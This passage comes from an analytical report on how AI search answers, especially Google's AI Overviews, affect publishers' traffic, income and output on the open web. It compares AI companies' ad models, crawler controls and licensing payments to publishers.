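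Reports about zero-click searches can mislead in a similar way, because most of these searches would have ended without a click even if Google had not shown an AI Overview. The research firm SparkToro calculated that as many as 68% of US Google searches in early 2026 ended without a visit to another website, but this includes searches in which people looked up the weather, corrected a misspelling or gave up. In the experiment by Agarwal and Sen, 60% of searches ended without an organic click when people could see Overviews, and half still did when the extension hid them. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) found that only 31.1% of Google queries (and 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions) were followed by visits to outside websites, in desktop data that end in July 2025, when Overviews were much less common.

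The launch of Overviews in France in July 2026 should allow a cleaner comparison than these. It came two years after the US launch, so researchers can compare the same French sites' long traffic record before Overviews with the growing record since.

### Google's claims about volume and quality

Google says the total organic clicks it sends to websites have stayed roughly stable. In May 2025 Nick Fox, a senior Google executive, said that "from our point of view the web is thriving".

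That could be true even if publishers are losing traffic. Chartbeat covers publishers, while Google counts clicks to every kind of site, and some of the clicks that newspapers lost may have gone to forums or shops. Liu cites research in which Overviews increased activity in the Reddit communities they can cite. The number of searches may also have grown. If people search 19% more and each search produces 16% fewer clicks, the total stays the same. But websites would then have gained almost no clicks from the extra searches, so a stable total doesn't show that Overviews take no traffic from them.

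Liz Reid, who runs Google Search, has called the clicks that remain "higher-quality clicks". The idea is that Overviews mainly remove visits in which somebody glances at a page and leaves, so the remaining visits should look better on average. The June version of the experiment tested this by measuring whether people used the back button to return to the results, whether they left within ten seconds without doing anything, and how long they stayed. None of these differed meaningfully between people who saw Overviews and people who didn't.

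This is good evidence against Google's usual version of the claim. But it doesn't cover purchases or subscriptions, which matter more to many sites than time on the page. The pool shop, for example, might lose forty readers who only wanted advice and keep the one who buys algaecide.

### What flat ad clicks imply

In the experiment, websites lost 23 organic clicks per 100 searches with Overviews, while ads received about 2 clicks with or without the Overview. This is evidence against the simplest version of some critics' view that Google shows Overviews to move people from free links to ads. If one in ten of the lost clicks had gone to an ad, ad clicks would have more than doubled, and the researchers would very likely have noticed.

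The experiment could have missed smaller effects. At 2 ad clicks per 100 searches, each group made only about 300 ad clicks on these searches. Two counts of that size can differ by 16% by chance, and by more when a few people make many of the clicks. In the earlier invented example, a 3% rise in ad income was enough to pay for the answers, so the experiment can't show whether Overviews make money. It also didn't measure what advertisers paid for each click, or whether people who like Overviews will still be using Google next year.

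Where Overviews appear may be more informative than their effect on ads. Searches that produced an Overview drew less than half as many ad clicks as other searches, even when the Overview was hidden, so Google was showing Overviews mostly where it had little ad income to lose. This is consistent with Google protecting its revenue, but also with Google writing summaries for people who ask questions, since people who ask why algae grows are seldom shopping. Either way, websites lost more than a third of their clicks on these searches, with no visible harm to Google's ads.

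### Data that would settle the dispute

Google could answer most of these questions by hiding Overviews from a random 1% of its users for a year and publishing the results. The useful figures would be searches per person, organic clicks by type and size of website, ad income, and the share of people who moved to a rival, all reported separately for phones and desktops. Agarwal told Seufert that Google must already have run such experiments internally. An outside auditor would need the underlying counts, because an average over all websites could hide a large loss for small ones.

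Publishers have the missing evidence on the quality of visits from Google. They know how many of these visitors buy something, subscribe or come back, and could compare those rates between subjects where AI Overviews are common and subjects where they are rare.

The search-marketing firm Zyppy used the new opt-out control to withdraw its own site from Google's AI features for most of September 2026. Southern (2026), in *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks*, reports the estimated share of clicks that came from those features, along with a possible rise in clicks on the site's ordinary listings. The test measures what a site loses when it alone opts out, but not what it would gain if the Overview disappeared, because Google still shows an Overview written from other sites' pages.

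## Does losing visitors reduce what the open web produces?

A website that loses a third of its search visitors may earn less, publish less, close, put its pages behind a paywall, or carry on much as before. Four measures would show which is happening: publishers' income, the amount and quality of new material, the number and variety of websites, and how much people and crawlers can still read freely. The best data are on what people write in question-and-answer forums. Data on income and free access are partial, and there is very little data on the number of sites.

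### Income and jobs

Piano, a company that sells subscription software to publishers, studied hundreds of websites during 2025. Silberman's *Benchmark update* reports that their search traffic fell by 36% and their revenue by 16%. Most of the lost visitors had viewed only one page in a month. Such single-page visitors fell from 18% of the total audience to 12%, and supplied only 0.3% of new subscription revenue. The number of search visitors who came at least four days a month hardly declined.

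The 16% fall seems to cover only new subscriptions sold to search visitors, not everything these publishers earn. Silberman says that new subscription revenue per search visitor rose by 31%. If 64% of the visitors remain and each brings in 1.31 times as much, revenue is about 84% of what it was, which matches the 16% fall. The figure therefore leaves out advertising, and somebody who reads one page and leaves still sees the ads on it. Part of the 31% may also come from higher prices, since Piano's *The great traffic reckoning* lists price rises as one way its clients have kept revenue growing.

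Business Insider depended much more on traffic. Its former chief executive warned in 2025 that 70% of the business was sensitive to swings in visits. *Business Insider to cut 25% of staff* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company cut 21% of its staff in May 2025, trimmed the newsroom again early in 2026, and announced a further 25% cut in December. The two larger cuts alone would remove about 41% of the jobs if nobody was hired in between. The new chief executive blamed AI answers as well as unreliable traffic from search and social media.

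Reach, which owns the Mirror and dozens of local British titles, lost 55% of its Google referrals in a year (Holloway, 2026, *Reach plc share price slumps to 52-week low after Google traffic collapse*). A month later, it planned to cut about 220 editorial jobs and create 60 (Tobitt, 2026, *Reach to cut editorial team by further 160 jobs*).

Job cuts are a poor measure of the harm from AI answers, however, because news organizations cut jobs for other reasons too. The Telegraph announced up to 100 cuts while aiming to become a "global, AI-powered" business (Brooker (2026), in *Telegraph cuts up to 100 jobs*), which sounds more like replacing staff with AI than losing readers to it. *BBC to cut local radio and regional TV news* (Ponsford, 2026) reports that the BBC put 90 jobs at risk in local radio and regional television, but a licence fee rather than web traffic pays for most of its work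 in Britain. Reach and Business Insider are more convincing examples because a fall in traffic was measured before the cuts.

Hiring data from the earlier years are less worrying. In *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, Zhao and Berman compared job advertisements for editorial and other roles at 30 large news publishers. Hiring of all kinds declined after the pandemic, but the editorial share of advertisements didn't fall after ChatGPT appeared and sometimes rose. Newsrooms may still have shrunk, and the study came out before the cuts of late 2026.

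### What people stopped writing

Stack Overflow is a public forum where programmers answer one another's questions. Activity there fell by 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release, according to research cited in *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026). For *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) sampled 30 questions a day from 2020 to 2025 and used an AI model to sort them by difficulty. Basic questions declined most, from a third of the total to about 7%, while the share of advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%.

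These are shares, so they don't show that people now ask a larger number of advanced questions. At those percentages, that number grows only if the total number of questions stays above about 28% of its old level. On a smaller forum for programmers who use the Ethereum blockchain, the total fell by about 90%, from 8,316 questions in 2022 to 873 in 2025. *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) says that a slump in cryptocurrency could explain much of that drop, and that the forum's experts had begun to leave years earlier.

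Losing a basic question about a popular programming language may matter little, because the archive probably already contains the answer. Losing questions about new tools that few people have written about would matter more. Han and colleagues conclude that the decline in easy questions occurred almost entirely on well-covered topics, but their estimates are less clear. The share of basic questions fell by an extra 0.13 percentage points a week on well-covered topics and 0.11 on thinly covered ones. The second estimate isn't statistically significant, perhaps because it is based on far fewer questions.

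Other communities have held up better than Stack Overflow. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) compared Reddit communities where people ask factual questions with a control group. Monthly posts rose 5.1% relative to the controls, with a 95% confidence interval from a 3.4% fall to a 14.5% rise. This interval excludes a loss as large as Stack Overflow's in the period studied, although the largest changes came after the study's main window.

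The forum results show that AI answers can reduce what people publish, but they don't show that losing readers has the same effect. On a forum, the person with the question writes part of the page, so if that person asks a chatbot instead, no one writes the page. The pool shop doesn't need anyone to post a question before it writes a page, so it might still write the next one even if AI Overviews halved its visits.

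Wikipedia is a better test, since most of its readers never edit. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (2025) found that after ChatGPT's release, articles resembling its output lost more views than other articles. They also seemed to get fewer edits, but that result was inconclusive, and editors may react more slowly than readers. According to a review of earlier research in *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (2026), AI tools make it easier for new editors to start but raise the standard expected of them. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, which found a 5% loss of search visits from Overviews, didn't measure editing.

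Zhao and Berman compared news sites with 100 large retail sites before and after November 2022. Relative to the retailers, buttons and other interactive elements on news sites rose by 68% and advertising and tracking code rose by 50%, while the elements that mark out articles and sections fell by 31%. That fall is measured in pieces of page code rather than stories, and it isn't quite statistically significant after correcting for testing several outcomes. The extra advertising code suggests that publishers are trying to earn more from each remaining visit, which probably makes the pages worse for readers.

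Publishers might also write for narrower audiences. *AI Information Synthesis and Content Polarization* (Liu and Zhu, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which publishers divide limited space between facts everybody wants and material for particular tastes. A site covering a new plant-based food, for example, could explain the food's nutrition or how it suits a sustainable lifestyle. Once AI answers are reliable enough to draw readers away, the readers least attached to a site leave first, so the site has less reason to provide general facts. Business Insider's plan to become essential to specific audiences fits this prediction, but one company's plan is weak evidence for it.

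### Counting the websites

Google's Sundar Pichai said in May 2025 that the number of pages available for indexing had grown by 45% since 2023, according to mr-branding's *Google’s Legal Filing Sparks Confusion Over the Open Web* (2025). If that is right, publishing as a whole has continued. But one person with an AI model can generate thousands of pages a day, so the figure is weak evidence of how many independent sites there are or whether readers value them.

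Reach is shutting three local news sites, Kent Live, Aberdeen Live and Galway Beo. It said this was because they serve some of the few local markets where it isn't the dominant publisher. When a publisher retreats in this way, competition and variety in local news may disappear first.

Small sites seem to be at greatest risk, but there is little data on them. Small publishers lost the most search traffic in Chartbeat's figures, which define "small" as 1,000 to 10,000 page views a day, according to Neowin's *AI Overviews are crushing small publishers*. Total traffic across all publishers fell by only 6%, as readers came by other routes. A retired chemist who writes about pool water probably has far fewer than 1,000 daily views and no analytics contract, so his site wouldn't appear in these figures.

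### Causes older than AI answers

In a court filing on 5 September 2025, Google's lawyers described the open web as "already in rapid decline". They were opposing a government proposal to make Google sell its advertising exchange, AdX, and argued that a sale would speed up the decline and harm publishers who rely on display ads. Search Engine Roundtable's *New Google Court Doc* (2025) contrasted the statement with executives' assurances that spring that the web was thriving. Lichtenberg's *Google got caught saying the open web is in ‘rapid decline’* (2025) reports that Google then said it had meant "open-web display advertising", which is banners and similar ads on independent websites.

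The explanation is plausible, because the filing's evidence concerned advertising. Websites' share of the display ads bought through AdWords, Google's tool for advertisers, fell from over 40% in January 2019 to 11% in January 2025, according to PiunikaWeb (2025). The explanation isn't very reassuring, since those ads pay for many open websites. However, websites would have sold about as many ads as before if advertisers bought 3.6 times as many in total. AI Overviews had been public for less than eight months by the end of that period, so they can't explain much of the fall.

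By the third quarter of 2026, Google was charging more for each Network ad than a year earlier, which counts against another common explanation, falling ad prices.

The starting month also affects how steep the loss of traffic looks. Google search referrals to more than 2,500 news sites fell by 33% in the year to November 2025, according to Chartbeat data in the University of Oxford's *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%*. Measured from May 2023, they fell by 21%, and referrals from all outside sources fell by 24% (beSpacific's *Global publisher*). Search referrals must therefore have risen by about 18% between May 2023 and November 2024, the month of the US presidential election. *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) also measures from November 2024 and shows visits to top American news sites falling by 30% by August 2026.

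Social media contributed to the decline. Referrals from X were 46% below their May 2023 level, Press Gazette reports. Zhao and Berman found that visits to large news sites began falling in early 2023, more than a year before AI Overviews. Search referrals held steady then, but fewer people visited directly. Some readers may have moved to video. In a survey of 280 media leaders, 70% worried that independent creators were taking attention from journalism, according to PPC Land, but the survey didn't measure readers' habits.

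The experiment by Agarwal and Sen implied that Overviews reduce websites' clicks from Google by about 16%. That would account for about half of the 33% fall, or three-quarters of the 21% fall. For news, the share is probably smaller, because Google summarizes news less often than most subjects.

### Paywalls and blocked crawlers

Subscriptions at The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal are growing faster even as traffic to news sites shrinks, according to a passage quoted in *In Graphic Detail*. Both charged readers long before AI answers existed. The Daily Mail is a more telling case because it is a mass-market site that began selling subscriptions in Britain in 2024 and in North America in 2025. Business Insider plans a premium tier for early 2027. But The Guardian's income from voluntary contributions is growing too, so a publisher can ask readers for money without shutting out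 those who don't pay. These examples don't show how much journalism has moved behind paywalls.

About a quarter of the thousand most popular websites restrict AI crawlers, compared with a tenth of the top million, according to figures cited in *When Search Eats the Web* (2026). The paper models a web in which the best publishers restrict access first because they have other ways to earn money, so the quality of what remains open falls. The figures fit the model, but large sites are also more likely to have staff who keep track of crawlers, which could explain the difference.

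Zhao and Berman found that a fall in a site's visits one week didn't make it more likely to start blocking AI crawlers the next. Their data end before AI Overviews, and publishers who blocked crawlers then may have been objecting to unpaid copying rather than reacting to lost readers. Blocking itself seems to have reduced visits by about 7% over the following six weeks, relative to sites that hadn't blocked. The effect was no longer statistically significant after about 20 weeks and didn't appear among smaller publishers.

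Restrictions aimed at AI can affect other uses of the web. Three of the 24 publishers in the study that blocked AI crawlers, all sites owned by News Corp, added rules for web-archiving crawlers at around the same time. Lichtenberg reports that in August 2025 the personal finance site WalletHub went further and withdrew 40,000 pages from Google's index, so far fewer people will find them, though anyone can still open them.

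### When a lost visit does little harm

Some of the lost visits were to pages that added almost nothing. Piano says weather, horoscopes and service articles lost the most traffic. Readers don't need twenty sites repeating the same weather forecast, so society loses little if ten of them close.

But a page that earns little can still be valuable. Silberman cites figures from November 2025 in which AI results appeared on 26% of science searches and 16% of health searches, but only 5.4% of news searches. Estimates of how often AI results appear overall vary widely and have risen since, but the ranking suggests that explanatory pages are more exposed than news. *Charity websites hit by rollout of Google AI answers* (McPhee, 2026) reports that health charities have lost visits to Google's summaries. A charity may not need the advertising income, but it can't offer further help to people who don't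 visit its site.

Users benefit from faster answers. The experiment with hidden Overviews found no gain in satisfaction, so the time saved on ordinary searches may be small. Programmers save much more, because the median wait for a first answer on the Ethereum forum was 12.83 hours in 2025, while a chatbot replies in seconds. But when a programmer asks a chatbot instead of the forum, the next person with the same problem finds no public answer, and experts have no chance to correct any mistake in the chatbot's reply.

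AI also makes publishing cheaper, which could keep sites going with fewer visitors. Suppose an article costs $50 to write and earns one cent a visit, so it needs 5,000 visits to break even. If it loses 38% of those visits, AI would have to cut the cost to $31 for it to break even. A cut that size is realistic for an article that rewrites known facts, but much less so for one whose author had to test six pool vacuums or sit through a council meeting. Cheaper writing may therefore favor copied material over original work. McClatchy, an American newspaper company, plans to rebuild itself around AI after executives told staff that the local journalism behind its business was no longer viable (Keierleber, 2026, *After gutting newsrooms, McClatchy plans to rebuild itself around AI*). Zhao and Berman found no sign that large publishers had used AI to produce more text.

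Specialist review sites do a lot of this first-hand testing. Tobitt (2026) reports in *Fresh redundancies at Future as tech brands hurt by AI Overviews* that the British audience of Tom's Guide, a technology review site, has fallen by 55% since before AI Overviews launched, and that its owner, Future, is cutting jobs.

| Type of site | Position so far | Likely effect on the open web |
|---|---|---|
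| Newspapers with many subscribers | Gaining subscribers despite lower traffic | Reporting continues, mostly behind paywalls |
| Mass-market news | Losing traffic and staff | Fewer reporters and local sites |
| Technology reviews | Large loss of audience at Tom's Guide | Less first-hand testing if cuts continue |
| Programming forums | Far fewer questions | Fewer public answers to simple problems |
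| Reddit | No early fall in factual questions | Discussion continues, on one company's platform |
| Wikipedia | Fewer search visits, unclear effect on editing | Small so far, but editors may react slowly |
| Health charities | Fewer visits | Advice may stay online but reach fewer people |
| Hobby sites | Almost unmeasured | Unknown |

Hobby sites are the hardest to judge from commercial data. A chemist who runs one has no advertising income to lose and no staff to dismiss, and might keep writing for years with hardly any readers or stop next month without anyone recording it.

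## Do AI companies with other sources of income treat websites differently?

Google earns most of its money from advertising, so its record alone can't show whether advertising is the reason it treats websites as it does. Other AI platforms answer the same questions but earn their money in other ways. If the source of revenue drives behavior, companies paid by subscribers or business customers should differ from companies paid by advertisers in how often they link to websites, how much they pay them and how easily websites can opt out.

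### Six companies compared

A publisher's main control over crawlers is robots.txt, a file that specifies which of the site's pages each named crawler may copy. Compliance is voluntary, and the degree of control also depends on how a company divides its crawling. OpenAI gathers pages for training with GPTBot and for search with OAI-SearchBot, so a site can block one and allow the other, while Google uses Googlebot for both purposes.

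The table's OpenAI and Anthropic entries on ads come from the companies' own announcements. Most of the entries on payments come from Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time*, and Tobitt (2026), in *Who's suing AI and who's signing*. The last column converts figures in SEOmator's *GEO Data Report, October 2026* (2026), which draws on data from Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for more than 20% of the web. The column uses September figures because a change in ChatGPT's links distorted the October count.

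| Company | Main income | Ads with answers | Publisher controls | Payments to publishers | Visits sent per 1,000 pages crawled, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Subscriptions and business customers, plus ads since February 2026 | Yes, on the free and cheapest plans (since February 2026) | Separate crawlers for training and search (October 2026) | More than a dozen licenses (by August 2026), no share of ad income (June 2026) | 2.9 |
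| Anthropic | Business contracts and subscriptions (February 2026) | None (February 2026) | Separate crawlers for training and search (October 2026) | First news license, with the Associated Press (November 2026) | 1.8 |
| Microsoft | Software and cloud services (2026) | Yes, in Copilot (since 2023) | One crawler for search and AI (July 2026) | New deals (2025) and an experimental pay-per-use marketplace | 26 |
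| Perplexity | Subscriptions (2026) | Removed (by June 2026) | Sites can block its crawler by name (October 2026) | Shared ad income from late 2024 until it dropped ads | 0.4 |
| Meta | Advertising (2025) | Uses AI chats to choose ads on its other services (since December 2025) | Sites can block its AI crawler by name (October 2026) | Up to $50 million a year to News Corp (2026) | No AI product that sends visits |
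| Google | Advertising (2026) | Yes (since October 2024) | One crawler for search and AI, with a newer opt-out for AI features (2026) | License for the Associated Press's news feed (January 2025) | 270 |

The number of visits a company sends to websites doesn't closely follow its source of income. Google and Meta both depend on ads, yet they are at opposite ends of the last column. Perplexity no longer runs ads and sends fewer visits per page than OpenAI, which now does. The two companies that send the most, Google and Microsoft, both run search engines that show ordinary links, and those links supply most of Google's 270 visits. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how many people click through from Google's AI answers.

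Payments to publishers don't seem to depend on how AI companies make their money either. OpenAI signed many of its licenses before it sold any ads, Meta pays although it makes most of its money from ads, and Anthropic, which refuses to run ads, was the last large AI company to license news.

### How to read the crawl-to-referral ratio

Cloudflare publishes its figures the other way up, as pages crawled per visit. Belson and Rhea, in *The crawl before the fall… of referrals*, give the method:

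**crawl-to-referral ratio = pages a company's crawlers request ÷ page visits that arrive naming that company**

When somebody clicks a link, the browser usually sends the new site a Referer header, which identifies the site the visitor came from. In September, OpenAI's crawlers requested 340 pages for every visit that arrived with a header naming ChatGPT.

The ratios don't count visits that arrive without the header. Belson and Rhea point out that Claude's app doesn't send one, and they believe other companies' apps don't either, so the ratios may make AI companies appear to send websites fewer visits than they do. In October, ChatGPT's links on the web largely stopped sending the header too. ChatGPT also adds a tag to the addresses it links to, so SEOmator could measure the change on its own site. In the week starting 20 September, 149 of 322 tagged visits had the header. Four weeks later,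 only three of 601 did. OpenAI's ratio more than doubled that month, to 782:1, while the visits it sent to SEOmator's site rose by 48%.

Even September's figure is probably too high. By the middle of the month, about half of the visits from ChatGPT to that site lacked the header. If the same was true everywhere, OpenAI's real ratio was about 170:1, though one site that sells search software to marketers is hardly typical.

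The ratio also gets worse when a company crawls more, even if it sends as many visitors as before. Perplexity's ratio went from 111:1 in January to 4,049:1 in October, largely because its crawler became much more active. Much crawling is wasted. Conroy reports in *Making AI search smarter* that more than half of the page requests from well-behaved bots fetch pages that haven't changed. The ratio also covers only sites that use Cloudflare. Search Engine Journal describes an analyst who compared Cloudflare's figures with a smaller set of sites and found that one platform's ratio roughly doubled.

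Cloudflare has a commercial interest in these figures. It sells publishers tools to block crawlers or charge them, and a ratio of thousands to one helps it sell those tools. Nearly 80% of leading AI companies are also its customers. There is still little reason to distrust the counts, because Cloudflare's method is public and outsiders such as SEOmator have used its data to correct a misleading figure. But its interest is a good reason to ask for other measures, such as the number of visits per AI answer.

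### ChatGPT before and after ads

Comparing OpenAI before and after it introduced ads is a cleaner test than comparing different companies, because its income changed while much else about it stayed the same. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) announced the plan to show ads on 16 January, with five principles that include promises that ads won't influence answers and that OpenAI won't optimize for time spent in ChatGPT. None of the five concerns the websites that the answers draw on. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) records that ads began on 9 February for American adults on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan.

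OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026) introduced payment per click in May, and by August advertisers in most campaigns were paying for clicks or for results such as sales. OpenAI now earns money when people leave ChatGPT for an advertiser's site. But if somebody asks which pool vacuum to buy, a free link to the pool shop competes with the ad for the same click. Brin and Page's example of the airline's ad involved the same conflict.

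The traffic figures don't show such an effect yet. ChatGPT's share of the referrals Cloudflare counts rose from 0.18% in January to 0.90% in July, five months after the first ads. It then fell to 0.41% in September, while OpenAI was introducing ads in more countries. The fall could be an early effect of the ads, but part of it may come from the missing headers. The figures also combine all kinds of questions, and any effect of ads would be largest on questions about shopping.

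Publishers' terms haven't visibly changed. In June a conference moderator asked Varun Shetty, who runs OpenAI's media partnerships, whether publishers would share the income from ads shown beside their content. He replied, "Not at this point" (Tobitt, 2026, *OpenAI not planning to share advertising revenue with publishers*). Shetty also said he didn't see traffic as the "core value" of appearing in ChatGPT's search.

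OpenAI's deals with publishers seem to have continued on similar lines. According to Digiday, the news site Axios signed an agreement in January 2025 that lets ChatGPT use its articles to answer questions, with attribution and links. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced a partnership with the Brazilian groups Folha and UOL that similarly lets ChatGPT summarize their journalism. Future (2026), the owner of Tom's Guide, renewed its deal on 3 December. Prices are mostly secret, so OpenAI may be paying more or less than it did before it had ads.

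Publishers can end up with a worse bargain even if their terms stay the same. OpenAI's new income from ads depends partly on publishers' work, but publishers get none of it. Digiday's *'A bitter pill'* reported that publishers were worried about this before the ads appeared.

The test is also weak so far because the ads bring in little revenue. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported ad revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion at the end of August. Google's search business earns about 250 times as much. OpenAI plans to expand its ad business, and The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* reports that it has brought in two outside advertising companies. A company may behave quite differently once ads pay for a large part of its costs.

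### Anthropic's refusal of ads

Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* rules out ads in conversations with Claude, its AI assistant, and says the company earns its income from business contracts and paid subscriptions. It illustrates its main argument with a user who mentions sleeping badly. Ads would give the assistant a reason to look for something to sell, instead of only looking for the cause. Anthropic adds that even ads kept separate from the answers would reward the company for keeping people talking, and that advertising tends to spread once a company depends on it.

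Anthropic's pledge to keep Claude ad-free was also marketing. Axios' *Anthropic pledges ad-free Claude, with a Super Bowl shot at ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced it on 4 February alongside a television commercial aimed at rivals that show ads. Anthropic left open the possibility of revisiting the policy and promised to explain its reasons if it does.

More importantly for websites, the argument is only about users. Subscriptions don't reward Anthropic for sending someone with a green pool to the shop's page.

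In Anthropic's case, product design predicts visits to websites much better than the source of income does. In January 2026, its crawlers requested 47,778 pages for each visit to a website that Cloudflare could count from Anthropic, compared with 1,308 for OpenAI. Dataconomy (2025) had earlier reported that Anthropic couldn't confirm Cloudflare's figures and that its new web search was sending a growing number of visits. By October 2026, the ratio had fallen to 484:1, though Anthropic's sources of income and ad policy hadn't changed. SEOmator attributes the drop to Claude showing people more links.

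Anthropic's business doesn't rely on ads, but the company wasn't quick to pay publishers either. Media executives said in August that Anthropic believed its use of their content was covered by fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission. EconoTimes' *Canadian Publishers Sue Anthropic Over Alleged Use of News in Claude* (2026) reports that Canadian news publishers sued the company in October, both for training on their content and for retrieving their pages to answer users' questions. A few weeks later, Anthropic licensed election-night data from the Associated Press.

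### Four ways of paying publishers

Most publishers that have AI deals get a flat license fee. News Corp's agreement with OpenAI, signed in 2024, is worth $250 million over five years. In The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026), Rob Kelly, who tracks such deals, calls the income nearly pure profit because the publisher has already paid for the journalism. In 2024 nearly all the deals covered training. By his count, training is now the emphasis in 40% to 50% of them, as AI companies pay more for material they can use when somebody asks a question.

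A flat fee doesn't depend on how many people read the publisher's site, and it goes to publishers the AI company chooses. Shetty said that OpenAI picked a few trusted publishers in each of its priority markets, which leaves out nearly every site on the web.

The chosen publishers may also get better treatment in the answers. *OpenAI-licensed publishers got 48% more ChatGPT citations in June, study finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that ChatGPT cited news pages from OpenAI's partners an average of 10.2 times each, compared with 6.9 times for other publishers' pages. The license may not be the cause, because OpenAI presumably chose well-known publishers that ChatGPT would have cited often anyway. If the license is the cause, paying some publishers makes the others harder to find.

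Revenue sharing gives publishers part of what the AI company earns from answers that use their work. Perplexity began sharing ad income in late 2024, then removed its ads because it feared they would damage trust, which left no ad income to share. ProRata promises publishers half of its ad income, but Kelly said in September that, as far as he knew, it hadn't paid them yet. Yelp has negotiated a different kind of return from OpenAI. When someone asks ChatGPT for a plumber, the answer includes a button to request a quote through Yelp.

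Cloudflare launched a third method, Pay Per Crawl, as a private test in July 2025. A site owner decides whether each crawler may enter free, must pay or is blocked. PPC Land explains that a crawler that must pay receives a "payment required" message. If it repeats its request and agrees to pay, Cloudflare lets it in and handles the billing.

Conroy, writing for Cloudflare a year later, called crawling "a crude measure of value", since an AI company may fetch a page once and use it in thousands of answers. In an invented example, an AI company pays a tenth of a cent per crawl or per use. It crawls the pool shop's page 20 times in a year and uses it in 3,000 answers. The shop would earn 2 cents if paid per crawl and $3 if paid per use, the same as it would earn from 300 visits at one cent each.

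On 1 July 2026 Cloudflare began moving to this fourth method, which it calls Pay Per Use. One partner, the search company Ceramic.ai, pays publishers when their content appears in its results. Another, You.com, lets AI agents buy individual pieces of content as they need them. Microsoft's marketplace and a deal between Reach and Amazon also tie payment to use. Cloudflare calls its scheme an experiment and has not disclosed any prices.

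A shop paid by use has to trust the AI company's count, because it can't see the answers people get. If it charged by crawl, it could see each crawler arrive. Payment by use, like a flat fee, also doesn't depend on anyone visiting the shop.

### Bargaining power as a rival explanation

AI companies also differ in how much a publisher loses by blocking them, which may matter more than their sources of income. In October, Google accounted for 91% of the referrals Cloudflare counted across the web, Bing for 2.8% and Claude for 0.4%. Most sites would therefore lose far more traffic by blocking Googlebot than by blocking Anthropic's crawlers. If payment depends on bargaining power, the companies that publishers can block with little loss should pay first, regardless of how they make their money.

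Meta is the best comparison with Google. Both depend on advertising, so the incentive argument predicts that they treat publishers alike. But a publisher can refuse Meta's AI crawler without losing any visitors, and Meta pays News Corp as much as $50 million a year. Google could take similar text through its search crawler without paying.

Microsoft also fits the explanation. The Next Web (2026) notes that Bing gives publishers the same choice as Google, because blocking its crawler also means leaving its search results. But most sites lose far less by leaving Bing than by leaving Google, and Microsoft has been willing to pay.

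Some publishers treat training and search crawlers differently when an AI company runs them separately. In Cloudflare's October scan of 4,367 robots.txt files from leading sites, 639 disallowed OpenAI's training crawler and 292 disallowed its search crawler. In September, Cloudflare started blocking training crawlers by default on new customers' pages with ads but still allowed search crawlers, according to FutureCIO (2026).

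Whether blocking leads AI companies to pay is harder to establish. In *Content Independence Day, one year on*, Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear argue that Cloudflare's tools got publishers better deals by making content scarce. They count more than 50 agreements since 2023. But the Associated Press licensed its archive to OpenAI in 2023 and News Corp signed a deal in 2024, both before Cloudflare made blocking the default for new sites in July 2025. Scarcity therefore can't have started the market, though it may have improved later deals.

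Anthropic's case only partly supports the argument. IT之家's *被网站“断粮”，Anthropic首次掏钱买新闻内容授权* (2026) reports that some publishers had blocked Anthropic's crawler to force it to negotiate, and that the lack of current news limited Claude's answers. But publishers blocked the crawler for a long time without being paid. Anthropic signed a deal when it wanted live data for one particular night, and it signed with an agency that makes most of its money by selling such data. A block seems to work when the AI company needs something it can't easily get elsewhere, which isn't the case for advice about green pools.

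Fear of lawsuits, rather than blocking, could explain some of the payments. Folha settled its case against OpenAI by signing a commercial agreement. In September 2025 Anthropic settled with authors and book publishers for about $1.5 billion, or some $3,000 a work, Ehsan reports. Lawsuits, like blocking, favor publishers with money and famous archives, so the pattern of payments doesn't easily show which of the two led to them. Neither explanation depends much on whether the AI company sells ads.

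Six companies are too few to rule out that other sources of income affect how a company treats websites, especially since Google has both the largest advertising business and the most power over websites. But income alone would have been a poor predictor of how the other five behaved. How much websites stood to lose by blocking them would have been a better one.

The risk of losing search traffic also explains why publishers are trying to act together. *NYT, AFP and Economist join SPUR coalition on AI use of news* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that more than 40 new members, including The New York Times and The Economist, have joined a coalition that sets standards for how AI companies use and pay for news. If all the members blocked OpenAI's crawlers at once, ChatGPT's news answers would get worse and the members would lose few visitors. Blocking Googlebot together would hurt Google more than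 a single site's block would, but every member would lose its Google search traffic while the dispute lasted.

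## Did incentives predict how Google treated websites before AI answers?

Google made decisions that affected websites for two decades before it launched AI Overviews, and critics often used the way it earned money to predict or explain those decisions. The incentive argument can therefore be tested over a much longer period than a comparison of today's AI companies allows.

### Rules for scoring

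Even a forecast made in advance should count only if Google could have done something that contradicted it. "Google will do whatever earns it the most in the long run" doesn't qualify, because it fits both a decision to remove advertising cookies from Chrome and a decision to keep them.

The choice of cases can also distort the score. Suppose Google made 100 decisions that affected websites, 20 of them harmful, and regulators investigated 15 of the harmful ones and one of the others. Someone who always predicted harm would be right in 15 of the 16 investigations but in only 20 of the 100 decisions. Most well-documented cases come from investigations and lawsuits, so a fair score has to include decisions that nobody investigated or sued over.

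Google's conduct and its effect on websites also need separate scores.

### Shopping and flights

Price-comparison sites charge shops for clicks, and the same shops buy ads from Google. De Cornière and Taylor's model predicts that a search engine will steer users away from such sites, because they compete for its advertisers.

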